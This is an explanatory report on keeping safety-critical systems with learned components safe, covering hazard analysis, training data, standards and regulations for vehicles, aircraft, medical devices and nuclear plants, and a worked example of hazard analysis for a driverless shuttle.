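# Keeping AI-based safety-critical systems safe, from design to retirement

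## What makes a system safety-critical, and what a learned component changes

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or misbehaviour can kill or injure people or damage the environment. Examples include car brakes, aircraft flight controls, infusion pumps and the protection systems of nuclear plants. Engineers long built these systems from hardware and hand-written software alone. Manufacturers now also use learned components, which get their behaviour from training on data, such as a neural network that finds road signs in a camera image. Keeping a safety-critical system safe means holding its risk to an acceptable level from first concept to retirement. A learned component makes that harder because nobody wrote down how it should reach its answers.

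Harm means injury to people or damage to the environment, whether immediate, as in an explosion, or over years, as after a toxic release. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. This definition comes from the international guide on safety terms, and *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a handbook from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), also uses it.

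| System | Hazard | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Car that drives itself | The car enters a junction without stopping | Collision with crossing traffic |
| Aircraft flight control | The nose pitches down without a command | Injured passengers, or loss of the aircraft |
| Infusion pump | The drug flows faster than the doctor prescribed | Overdose |
| Nuclear plant protection | The reactor keeps running outside its safe range of pressure or temperature | Release of radioactive material |

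A hazard does not always lead to harm. Suppose a pump runs too fast once in 100,000 infusions, and one in fifty of those overdoses seriously injures the patient. The likelihood of serious injury is then one in five million per infusion, and engineers can lower it by making these overdoses rarer or less dangerous.

A component's hazards also depend on the system it is used in. A network that detects signs cannot hurt anyone in a photo album, but it can if it is wired to a car's brakes. For this reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025).

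### From hazard to line of code

Bloomfield and Rushby divide conventional safety engineering into eight steps. For the infusion pump, engineers first describe the environment: the patient, the nurse, the drugs, the power supply, the sensors and the ways they fail. Second, they state the pump's function in that environment, which is to deliver a drug at a set rate. Third, they carry out a hazard analysis, looking for circumstances in which the pump and its environment together could hurt someone, such as over-delivery. Fourth, they derive safety requirements from each hazard, for instance that the pump must stop within one second whenever the flow exceeds the set rate by 10 per cent.

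In the fifth step, requirements validation, the engineers check whether the requirements deal with all the hazards, including any that the protections have introduced. For example, a pump that stops itself may cut off a drug that the patient cannot do without. The engineers therefore repeat the earlier steps until the list of hazards stops changing. They then specify how the pump is to work (step six), write the code and verify it against the requirements (step seven), and set out the whole argument for the pump's safety in a safety case (step eight).

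The result is a chain in which the 10 per cent rule is a sentence in the requirements, then an entry in the software specification, then one comparison in the code. A tester can run the pump at 1.09 and at 1.11 times the set rate and check how it responds. Since a single comparison governs everything in between, the tester can infer a good deal from those two tests about flows that nobody tried. An inspector can also start from any line of code and ask which requirement it serves.

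The lower part of this chain has held up well. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, although its methods are fairly elementary and consist of code review, automated checks that don't run the code, and testing. They attribute the accidents to failures in requirements validation and the steps before it. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two fatal crashes followed from a flight-control function called MCAS. Its designers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. Deciding what to require was therefore already the weak point. A learned component doesn't fix that, and it adds a new weakness in the lower part of the chain.

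### Where the chain breaks

The most common form of training, supervised learning, starts from pairs of inputs and correct outputs, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. For a sign detector, each x is an image and each y is the label and box that a person drew on it. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe the task as finding a function h that approximates the unknown function f behind the pairs. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of numbers, to reduce a "loss" that measures how far the outputs of h are from the labels. Developers hope that h will generalise, meaning that it will also be right about images outside the training set.

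The problems with a learned component begin at its specification. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which safety consultants wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, considers the requirement to identify humans in an image. Nobody can write down the right answer for every possible image, so the developers collect examples, and in practice the examples are the specification. Any mismatch between the examples and the written requirement carries over into the component's behaviour. In a worked example from Paterson and colleagues, a car for British roads learns from images taken in Germany, some of which show signs that do not apply in Britain. The developers have to find and remove those images. If they missed them, the training data would be wrong even though every written document was correct.

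Written specifications are incomplete too. The IET gives the example of a rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red light, which is wrong when the signal fails or a police officer waves the driver through. If ordinary software leaves a car stuck at the broken light, an engineer can trace its behaviour to the sentence in the specification that caused it, but with a learned component there may be no such sentence to find.

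Adelard remarks that an ordinary program could probably do the job if someone could state the right output for every input, but engineers sometimes use a learned component anyway. The avionics company Collins Aerospace, for example, has used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needs far more computing. Engineers can check a network's answers against such an algorithm where one exists, but they have nothing comparable for finding pedestrians.

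Reading the implementation does not help much either. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* notes that people cannot interpret the weights of a deep network, so an inspector cannot link a given weight to a given requirement. Testers of ordinary software measure what share of the code their tests have exercised, since an untested branch may hide an error. This check, which is standard in aviation, loses its value for a neural network because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, and a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage.

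That leaves testing from the outside, which the size of the input space makes difficult. A high-definition colour frame holds about 6.2 million values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible frames has some 15 million digits. Most of these frames are noise that no camera would deliver, but nobody can specify exactly which ones a camera could. The size would be manageable if the network behaved smoothly between tested points, as the pump does, but it often does not. A small change in the input, such as a patch of glare or a little sensor noise, can alter the output. Adelard concludes that success on two similar images is poor evidence about a third that lies between them.

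A learned component is also harder to repair. A programmer can correct one comparison in the pump's code and leave the rest alone. Developers usually correct a network by adding data and retraining it, which shifts its behaviour on all inputs, including those it used to get right, so they have to repeat all the tests.

Even so, a learned component is not random. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that a trained network responds consistently to similar inputs, in line with the statistics of its training data. Adelard agrees that the network's failures are systematic in principle, and recommends treating them as random only because nobody can predict which inputs will cause them.

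Specialists disagree about how far test results can make up for the lost traceability. Adelard thinks that in many cases no amount of testing will give the confidence that engineers expect of conventional software. SAE International and EUROCAE are more hopeful. Their draft aviation guidance, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), bases the case for a learned component largely on measured performance against set thresholds. But the draft also bars learned components from the two most critical of aviation's five grades of function, so the two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the loss affects steps six and seven. For a component with one known job, engineers can still describe the environment, analyse the hazards and set requirements for the whole system, and they can surround the weak part with stronger ones.

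### A fault, a shortfall or an attack

Harm can begin with a malfunction. In 2025 an Airbus A320 in cruise pitched down without a command while the autopilot stayed engaged, and several people on board were hurt, according to a meeting paper at ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation may corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. The European regulator's emergency directive, quoted in Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes*, more cautiously described a malfunction of one flight-control computer as "a possible contributing factor". That computer has no learned component. Functional safety is the branch of safety engineering that deals with whether electronics and software do their job correctly despite such faults.

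A system can also cause harm when nothing in it is broken. Engineers call this a performance insufficiency, a limit in what a fault-free system can do that leads to a hazard. In May 2026 the driverless taxi company Waymo filed a recall with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars might detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down but not stop. This could happen even with every sensor and processor working properly. A second recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), followed in July. Waymo's cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

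The limit often stays hidden until the system meets a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns the limit into hazardous behaviour. Poor visibility may be a triggering condition for Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving. NHTSA's *PE24031 Close Resume* lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in an inquiry into how the system performs when the road is hard to see. The link remains a suspicion, because the inquiry was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) described a potential failure to detect poor visibility and alert the driver in time.

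The remaining source is people who use the system in ways its designers did not intend, or who set out to defeat it. Misuse can be well-intentioned, as it would be if a hospital used a scan reader on children when its developers had trained and tested it on adults. Attacks on a learned component can be crude. The IET mentions stickers on a road sign that cause a network to misread it. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safety, which concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, from security, which concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. The sticker attack involves both, since the attacker harms the system's perception and the car may then harm a pedestrian.

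The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A second flight computer protects against a random breakdown in the first, but a second copy of the same network, given the same input, produces the same wrong answer. Adelard doubts whether the word "fault" applies inside a trained model, since no engineer designed the part that went wrong. Learned components therefore shift much of the safety work from guarding against breakdowns to finding out what the system cannot do even when nothing has broken.

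### Data sets, and models that stop learning

Developers divide their data by purpose. With 100,000 labelled images of road signs, they might use 70,000 as training data, from which the algorithm sets the parameters, and 10,000 as validation data, to compare versions during development. After they have compared fifty versions, the best one's validation score overstates its performance, because its lead is partly luck. Paterson and colleagues therefore set aside internal test data, perhaps another 10,000 images, for checking candidates for release. They also set aside verification data, which the developers never see and which is used only to check the finished model. If the developers start tuning the model to the verification results, the data no longer provides an independent check and somebody has to collect a new set.

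The terminology can confuse newcomers because safety engineers use "validation" to mean checking whether the requirements are the right ones, while machine-learning developers use it to mean a routine check during training. Many authors, including Adelard, also use "test data" for the independent set that Paterson and colleagues call "verification data".

All these checks apply to one set of parameters. A frozen model keeps that set after release and processes new inputs without learning from them. A continually learning model continues to adjust its parameters in service. The FAA calls the first "learned" AI and the second "learning" AI.

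Adelard assumes frozen models nearly throughout. If a model kept learning in service, its later behaviour would not be the behaviour that was tested, so its developers would have to show in advance that every change it could make to itself is safe. Adelard considers that infeasible in most cases. However, a frozen model can lose accuracy as seasons change and sensors age, because the data it receives in service then differs from the data used to develop it. This difference is known as distribution shift, and continual learning might help a model adapt to it.

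Most other guidance does the same. The FAA's first approvals are to cover only static models, and its European counterpart, EASA, for now accepts only supervised learning done offline, before the model enters service. The draft from SAE International and EUROCAE has the same limit, and NASA concentrates on static networks in its work on evidence for learned aircraft components. Developers can still improve a frozen model, but each improvement is a new version that people test and approve before it is used in a car or aircraft.

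### The lifecycle and who does what

Safety engineers plan this work as a lifecycle. The general standard that the IET follows divides it into sixteen phases, from concept and scope through hazard analysis, safety requirements and building the system to installation, validation, operation, modification and finally decommissioning. Anyone who modifies the system goes back to whichever earlier phase the change affects. A learned component adds a loop within the building phase, in which developers gather data, train, test and usually gather more data.

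Several parties share the work. For a stop-sign detector, the developer collects the images and trains the network. The car maker, as integrator, connects it to the brakes and is responsible for how the whole car behaves. The operator runs and maintains the cars and reports problems. An assessor who had no part in the development examines the evidence. Britain's nuclear sector, for example, expects an independent examination of a computer-based safety system as well as proof that it was developed well. The regulator sets the rules, decides whether the system may enter service where the law requires approval, and can demand a remedy afterwards.

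One company may hold several of these roles. Waymo develops its driving software and owns the cars in its recalls, so it knows which version each car runs. The roles are harder to manage when they are split between companies. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a customer will put it in a medical device, and so cannot describe the environment or analyse the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that whoever builds the application must do that work.

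## Finding out which laws and standards apply

Before designing anything, a team needs to know who could forbid the finished product and what evidence they will demand. No single law or standard covers all safety-critical systems with learned components. The rules for cars, aircraft, medical devices and machines developed separately, and many predate modern neural networks, so each team has to make its own list of the laws and standards that apply.

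The team first identifies what kind of product contains the AI and where it will be sold. A neural network is regulated as part of a machine in a factory press and as part of a medical device in a scanner, and the maker has to follow the law of every country where it sells the product. The team then writes down the learned component's role in the safety function, which brings the system to a safe state or keeps it there. The component might carry out that function, check the hardware that does, or only advise an operator. Next, the team finds out whether anybody must approve the product before use. In Europe a new car model needs approval before sale, whereas American car makers certify their own vehicles and the regulator gets involved afterwards. Finally, the team lists the laws and standards that apply and notes the edition of each, the evidence it requires and the person who will examine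 that evidence.

A team that starts with the AI standards rather than the law on its product can spend months on the wrong standards. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists standards and reports on bias, robustness, data quality and many other topics. Some of them are unfinished, and none replaces the law on the product.

Laws are binding, as are the conditions of an approval or a licence. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires them. In the EU, if a manufacturer follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, the authorities presume that the product meets the matching legal requirement. A manufacturer may use another method but has to prove that the product meets the requirement.

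The international standards bodies ISO and IEC also publish documents of different weight. They publish an International Standard when agreement is settled, a Technical Specification when the subject is still developing, and a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) when industry needs something quickly. A Technical Report contains only information, with no requirements to meet, so a supplier's claim to conform to one means very little.

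### Grading the learned component

Engineers can describe the component's part in the safety function with a scheme from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a Technical Report known as TR 5469. It fills a gap left by the established functional safety standards, which did not deal with AI and in some cases forbade it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) adopts the identical text as a national standard in India. One of the scheme's two scales, the usage level, records where the component sits.

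| Usage level | Position of the learned component |
|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without making the decisions, for example to diagnose faults |
| B1 | Only in development, as a tool for building a function that can decide automatically |
| B2 | Only in development, where the function cannot decide automatically |
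| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it |

The technology class indicates whether existing methods can make the component safe enough. Engineers can develop and review a class I component entirely under existing functional safety standards. A class II component needs additional methods, which the team can identify. No known methods reduce the risk of a class III component enough, so TR 5469 provides no route for using one at levels A1 to C. At level D the class makes no difference, and the component may keep learning in service, which the scheme excludes at every other level.

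Suppose a camera and a neural network stop a factory press whenever a hand comes within 30 centimetres of the tool. The network's level is A1 because it decides when to stop the press. It cannot be class I because nobody can review its millions of parameters one by one. It is class II if the team can find extra tests and design measures that reduce the risk enough, and class III if not. If it is class III, the team would have to remove the network from the safety function, perhaps by using a light curtain for the emergency stop instead.

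An infusion pump might use a much simpler model, a formula with three coefficients that engineers have fitted to bench measurements. The formula estimates the pressure in the tube from the motor's current and speed. It reports a suspected blockage to the pump's diagnostics but doesn't stop the pump, so it is level A2. The coefficients came from data, but an engineer can compare all three with what physics predicts, and TR 5469 allows class I for a learned model that people have analysed and verified in this way.

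The third system is a real proposal and is harder to classify. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a forecaster for ships that take on hydrogen as fuel. If hydrogen leaks, small neural networks estimate the leak rate from sensor readings, and a statistical model then predicts how the gas will spread. Operators see the forecast with its margin of error and can act early. An independent shutdown system, with no learned component, closes the valves when the concentration reaches the lower flammability limit, about 4 per cent. Flehmig and colleagues put the forecaster at level D because it cannot interfere with the shutdown.

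Level D looks generous. The forecaster is meant to let operators act before the shutdown has to, and TR 5469's example of level C is a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. A falsely reassuring forecast could also lead operators to wait, so that the shutdown has to act more often. If the forecaster is at level C, its developers can't let it learn in service, and they need additional methods if it falls in class II. Teams have an interest in choosing D, so an independent assessor should check the choice.

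The successor to TR 5469 is TS 22440, a Technical Specification in several parts. BSI, the British standards body, says a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft. The German standards body's entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems Part 3*, specifies that TS 22440 be used with the functional safety standards that already apply. For now, a team can take ideas from the drafts but cannot claim to conform to a finished specification.

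### Road vehicles

Four voluntary documents cover different parts of the safety work on a car. A hypothetical failure, in which an automatic braking system does not brake for a pedestrian, can show how they divide it.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers faults such as a failed memory chip in the braking computer. As *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains, engineers give each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, a grade that then applies to the safety goal and every requirement derived from it. The grade also determines how strongly the standard recommends particular development methods. ISO 21448 covers performance insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse, so it applies when all the hardware works but low sun has washed out the camera image.

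Perhaps the network missed the pedestrian because she was in a wheelchair and the training images contained few wheelchairs. ISO 21448 still applies to the car's behaviour, while ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the network. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the specification covers vehicle-level safety risks from wrong outputs, systematic errors and hardware faults in AI elements. Its table of contents lists a clause on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems, and long clauses on data sets, testing and monitoring in service. The specification doesn't cover AI-based software tools that developers use.

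If the car had no driver, somebody would also have to argue that the whole vehicle is safe enough. UL 4600, an American standard, sets out what this argument, called a safety case, should address, but it doesn't set a minimum level of performance for the vehicle.

ISO/PAS 8800 will probably change. ISO published it in December 2024 and already marks it as due for revision. ANSI's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026), a list of new projects, includes proposals from February 2026 for a Part 1 on definitions and a Part 2 on general requirements. A contract that cites ISO/PAS 8800 should therefore give the edition.

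Binding rules for driverless cars are newer. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for systems that do all the driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must provide an audited safety management system for the driving system's whole life, credible test environments (including any simulators), data recording in the vehicle, and monitoring after release. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk.

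The UN needed two sets of rules because countries belong to two different agreements. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the two sets are identical. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Under that agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The version for countries in this agreement is UN Regulation No. 185. According to the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The United States, Canada and China are outside the 1958 agreement and took part in the vote on the other version, a global technical regulation. A country has to write that regulation into its own law before it binds manufacturers there.

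Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to enter into force about a month after the vote, but François Guichard, the secretary of the UN working party behind them, told AFP it would be January 2027. A manufacturer would do better to plan on Guichard's date, since he is the official closest to the work, and confirm it with the national approval authority.

### Aircraft

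EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, classifies AI by the role left to people. In September, it described four levels to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026).

| EASA level | Relationship between the AI and people |
|---|---|
| 0 | The AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions |
| 1 | The AI assists a person, who decides |
| 2 | The AI decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
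| 3 | The AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

The Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes would be at EASA level 1, since the pilot decides. EASA's levels measure something different from the usage levels in TR 5469. The hydrogen forecaster would also be at level 1, whether its usage level is C or D. A component with a low EASA level can still affect safety, because a pilot may follow bad advice. EASA bases the amount of evidence it requires on both the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. For instance, a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently checks everything it produces.

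As of September 2026, none of EASA's detailed material on AI was binding. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA wrote it in response to the EU's AI Act and intends it to serve later as a framework for other areas of aviation. On 3 June 2026, the agency proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper, which is guidance to help applicants prepare and a basis for future rules. Applicants still have to satisfy existing aviation law and agree with EASA on how to show that a learned component complies with it.

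Industry guidance is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE had not published their draft, ARP6983 / ED-324, by late October 2026, when EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* listed a target date of 31 December. EUROCAE plans the supporting information and use cases for June 2027, so early users may have to apply the document without them.

### Medical devices and nuclear plants

The legal requirements for a medical device depend heavily on its class. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a table showing that the EU, the United States and Britain each have classes I to III, while Canada and Japan have four classes. Each authority applies its own rules and can put the same device in a different class, so a class number means little without the jurisdiction. In the United States, most class III devices need full approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. Many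 class II devices need only clearance, for which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

ISO 14971 is the general standard for managing risk in medical devices. A manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, reduces them, judges the remaining risk and keeps collecting information after sale. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk, so the manufacturer has to choose and justify its own. It applies to any medical device, so the manufacturer must also work out which hazards come from the learned component.

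The FDA published draft guidance on those hazards in January 2025. It sets out what a submission for a device with AI should contain, including a description of the data, evidence of the model's performance and, in some cases, a plan for monitoring it. Under separate guidance, a manufacturer can seek advance approval for planned model changes. FDA guidance is not binding even when final, but manufacturers who ignore it are likely to face more questions about their submissions. A team should check whether the agency has replaced the 2025 draft before relying on it.

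Nuclear law in Britain leaves more for the operator to justify. An operator needs a site licence and must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable and convince the Office for Nuclear Regulation that it has done so. Adelard's framework is part of the regulator's 2026 work on AI, but it is only advice. An operator may make its case another way, but should still expect questions about the weaknesses Adelard describes.

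### The EU's dates for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to many sectors and puts its heaviest product duties on "high-risk" systems. Most of those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, sets later dates for them.

| Learned component in | Main source of the duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
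| A medical device, lift or toy that needs outside assessment | AI Act, alongside the law on the product | 2 August 2028 |
| A machine | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with requirements specific to AI by 2 August 2028 |
| A car or aircraft | The sector's own law, whose authors must take the AI Act into account | Set by the sector's rules |

The biggest change is in the machinery row. The EU removed machines from the group of products to which the AI Act applies directly, and instructed the European Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The EU did not do the same for medical devices, lifts or toys, as the law firm Reed Smith notes in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

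Suppose the maker of the press with the hand detector sells its first machine in March 2027. The Machinery Regulation will apply by then, as its starting date is 20 January according to a briefing from the Northern Ireland Assembly, but the AI requirements may not. The consultancy IBF Solutions quotes a passage of the regulation that requires a stricter assessment procedure for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It isn't clear whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving. Manufacturers warned in a *Joint industry position* that authorities might interpret such provisions differently, and four European associations of machine makers asked for a postponement. The maker should therefore settle the question with an assessment body before it fixes the design.

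The EU also narrowed the term "safety component", on which much of the high-risk classification depends. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The explanatory text excludes functions that serve only convenience, efficiency or assistance to users. However, the definition still includes any component whose failure would endanger people or property, so it covers a steering network even if the supplier calls it a convenience feature.

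Products already on sale get some protection from the new duties. If a manufacturer lawfully sells at least one unit of a medical device before 2 August 2028, it can go on selling the same model afterwards without meeting those duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Retraining a learned component could end this protection if the authorities treat it as a significant change.

### Late standards and flexible rules

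Manufacturers have good reason to complain that standards lag behind products. Waymo was recalling driverless taxis in May 2026, a month before the UN adopted its rules for driverless vehicles. The European Union said it postponed the duties for high-risk AI partly because standards were late. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet legal requirements before anyone had agreed how to test for them.

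But slow committees are only part of the explanation. A standard records methods that experts believe to work, and ISO and IEC knew of none for class III components, so publishing sooner would not have produced any. A hurried standard could even do harm, because a manufacturer might treat compliance as proof of safety.

Many regulators prefer goal-based rules, which state the result and let the manufacturer choose the method. The UN took this approach with its rules for automated vehicles, which rely on a safety case and not on a single performance figure, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, praised the rules for not favoring any technology and said he expects them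 to reduce conflicts between national rules. A requirement to match a competent human driver also stays valid when a manufacturer replaces one type of network with another.

Goal-based law leaves somebody to decide how competent a human driver is and how much evidence is enough. The AI Act's high-risk requirements, on matters such as accuracy and robustness, are also broad goals, and they proved hard to apply without detailed standards. Such laws still need technical detail, but experts can keep it in documents that they can revise without a new act of parliament. On balance, this works better for a technology that changes this fast, but only where the regulator has people able to judge a manufacturer's argument. EASA advises aviation authorities to consider what expertise, test evidence and audit access they need, and recommends early, non-binding technical meetings with applicants. For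 a team whose product has no settled standard, such a meeting is the surest way to learn what evidence the regulator will accept while the design can still change.

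## Identifying hazards and deciding how safe is safe enough

Once a team knows which rules apply, it has to work out how its system could hurt someone and how much risk is acceptable. Both depend on where people will use the system, so the team starts there. Suppose a company plans a driverless shuttle along four kilometres of town road between a railway station and a hospital. A neural network finds pedestrians in the camera images, and the driving software uses its output to steer and brake.

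### Where the shuttle may drive

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the whole system to work. Engineers often write it as a table. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a format from ISO 34503, the standard for describing the ODDs of automated vehicles, for use with aircraft. Each entry gives an attribute, its values, and whether they are included or excluded.

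| Group | Attribute | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road | The mapped route, at up to 40 km/h | Every other road |
| Environment | Rain and snow | Rain up to 10 mm per hour | Heavier rain, any snow |
| Environment | Visibility | 100 metres or more | Less than 100 metres |
| Environment | Light | Daylight, or night with street lamps lit | Night with the lamps out |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users | Vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians | Crowds filling the road |

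This format can leave gaps in two ways. First, the table covers every combination of the values it includes, so the shuttle has to cope with heavy rain at night among cyclists, even if the team only pictured rain by day. Second, leaving an attribute out of the table means treating it as irrelevant to safety. This table omits low sun, though part of the route may run due east.

To find such gaps, the team reviews the omissions with people who know the route. It also compares the ODD, which describes the conditions the vehicle can handle, with the "target operational domain", which describes the conditions it will meet. The latter term comes from ISO 34503, and *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) contrasts it with the ODD. If the ODD excludes thick fog and weather records show it on twelve mornings a year, the operator needs a bus and a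 driver for those mornings.

In aviation, EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain and uses "ODD" only for those of the learned component. The component's ODD is more detailed: Werner and colleagues add columns for how often each value occurs and which sensor measures it. The ODD can also be wider than the system's domain. For example, the shuttle's developers might train the network on images with only 60 metres of visibility, so that the network isn't at its limit when the shuttle reaches its own.

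*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which covers driverless vehicles, requires the vehicle to recognise conditions such as rain, fog, light and road markings, and to anticipate leaving its ODD. At the boundary, it must carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which stops it in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 40 km/h, the shuttle needs about 15 metres to stop at that rate, plus 11 metres if it takes a second to react. With a visibility limit of 100 metres, it can therefore still stop within the visible distance if the fog thickens somewhat.

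A stop can be dangerous too. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, report that San Francisco's emergency services logged at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and that the fire department later put the number at 74. Nobody could definitively link any of these cases to an injury, but a stationary car can delay an ambulance, and needless stops make such delays more likely. For automated valet parking, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) lets a car continue if it only appeared to leave its operational design domain, for instance because of a brief positioning error.

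Some limits are hard for a vehicle to detect. The shuttle can carry a sensor for fog, but not one for gaps in its training data. Koopman and Widen give the example of a network trained on too few people in yellow clothing, which might not recognise a construction worker as a person.

### What failure modes miss

Adelard recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component. Engineers often start with failure mode and effects analysis, in which they list, for each part, how it could fail, what would happen as a result and what protection exists.

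| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dirt covers the lens | Pedestrians vanish from the image | Blocked-lens check, then a stop |
| Computer | Freezes | No new braking commands | Timer applies the brakes |
| Brake actuator | Does not respond | The shuttle keeps moving | Second brake circuit |
| Pedestrian detector | Misses a pedestrian | The shuttle does not brake | None |

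The last row is useful because it shows that one wrong output can kill somebody, with nothing to prevent it. But it doesn't show when the detector will miss a pedestrian. The method also examines one part at a time, so it tends to overlook accidents in which a normally correct action becomes dangerous.

One such accident happened in San Francisco in October 2023. Another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by the company Cruise. As Koopman and Widen recount, the robotaxi braked hard but hit her, and stopped. It then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath. Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, so a table of failures might well have omitted it.

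System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, examines how a system is controlled. The analysts name the harms they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every command, they ask in what contexts it would be hazardous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Here is the result for the shuttle's command to move off after a stop.

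| Command to move off | Context that makes it hazardous |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The shuttle is blocking the hospital's ambulance entrance |
| Given | A person is lying under or against the shuttle |
| Given too early | A passenger is still climbing aboard |
| Stopped too soon | The shuttle halts halfway across a junction |

The analysts then look for reasons the software might give the command in that context. Perhaps no sensor covers the space under the shuttle, or the software stops tracking a person who hasn't been detected for half a second. They use these reasons to write a constraint, such as requiring the shuttle to stay still after any contact until somebody confirms that nobody is underneath.

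That constraint worsens the hazard in the first row of the table, since a shuttle that waits for confirmation may block an ambulance. The team has to resolve the conflict, perhaps with a remote operator who can see all round the vehicle. Following the European Commission's 2022 rules would not be enough. Under those rules, manufacturers should aim for a stop and a minimal risk manoeuvre after an accident, and a team that programmed this as "always pull over" would recreate the Cruise hazard.

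STPA depends on the analysts' imagination and gives no probabilities. The failure-mode table remains useful for hardware such as cameras and brakes, for which engineers have failure rates, so many teams use both methods.

### Searching for triggering conditions

To fill in the detector's row, the team looks for the triggering conditions that make the detector miss people. One systematic way is to pair each set of conditions in the ODD with each driving behaviour the vehicle needs. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) lists 21 such behaviours. The shuttle's ODD has five stretches of road, four kinds of weather and three kinds of light, which make 60 sets of conditions. Pairing these with the 21 behaviours gives 1,260 combinations. For each one, the analysts ask what could make the sensors or the network fail, or make the software wrongly predict what others will do.

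The European Commission's rules call for scenarios from both expert reasoning and recorded data, and advise manufacturers to go beyond the values already recorded. The advice is sound, because surprises can come from things other than the weather. In another case in Koopman and Widen's paper, a robotaxi followed a long bus with a pivot in the middle. It tracked the front half of the bus and drove into the back half, which it had ignored.

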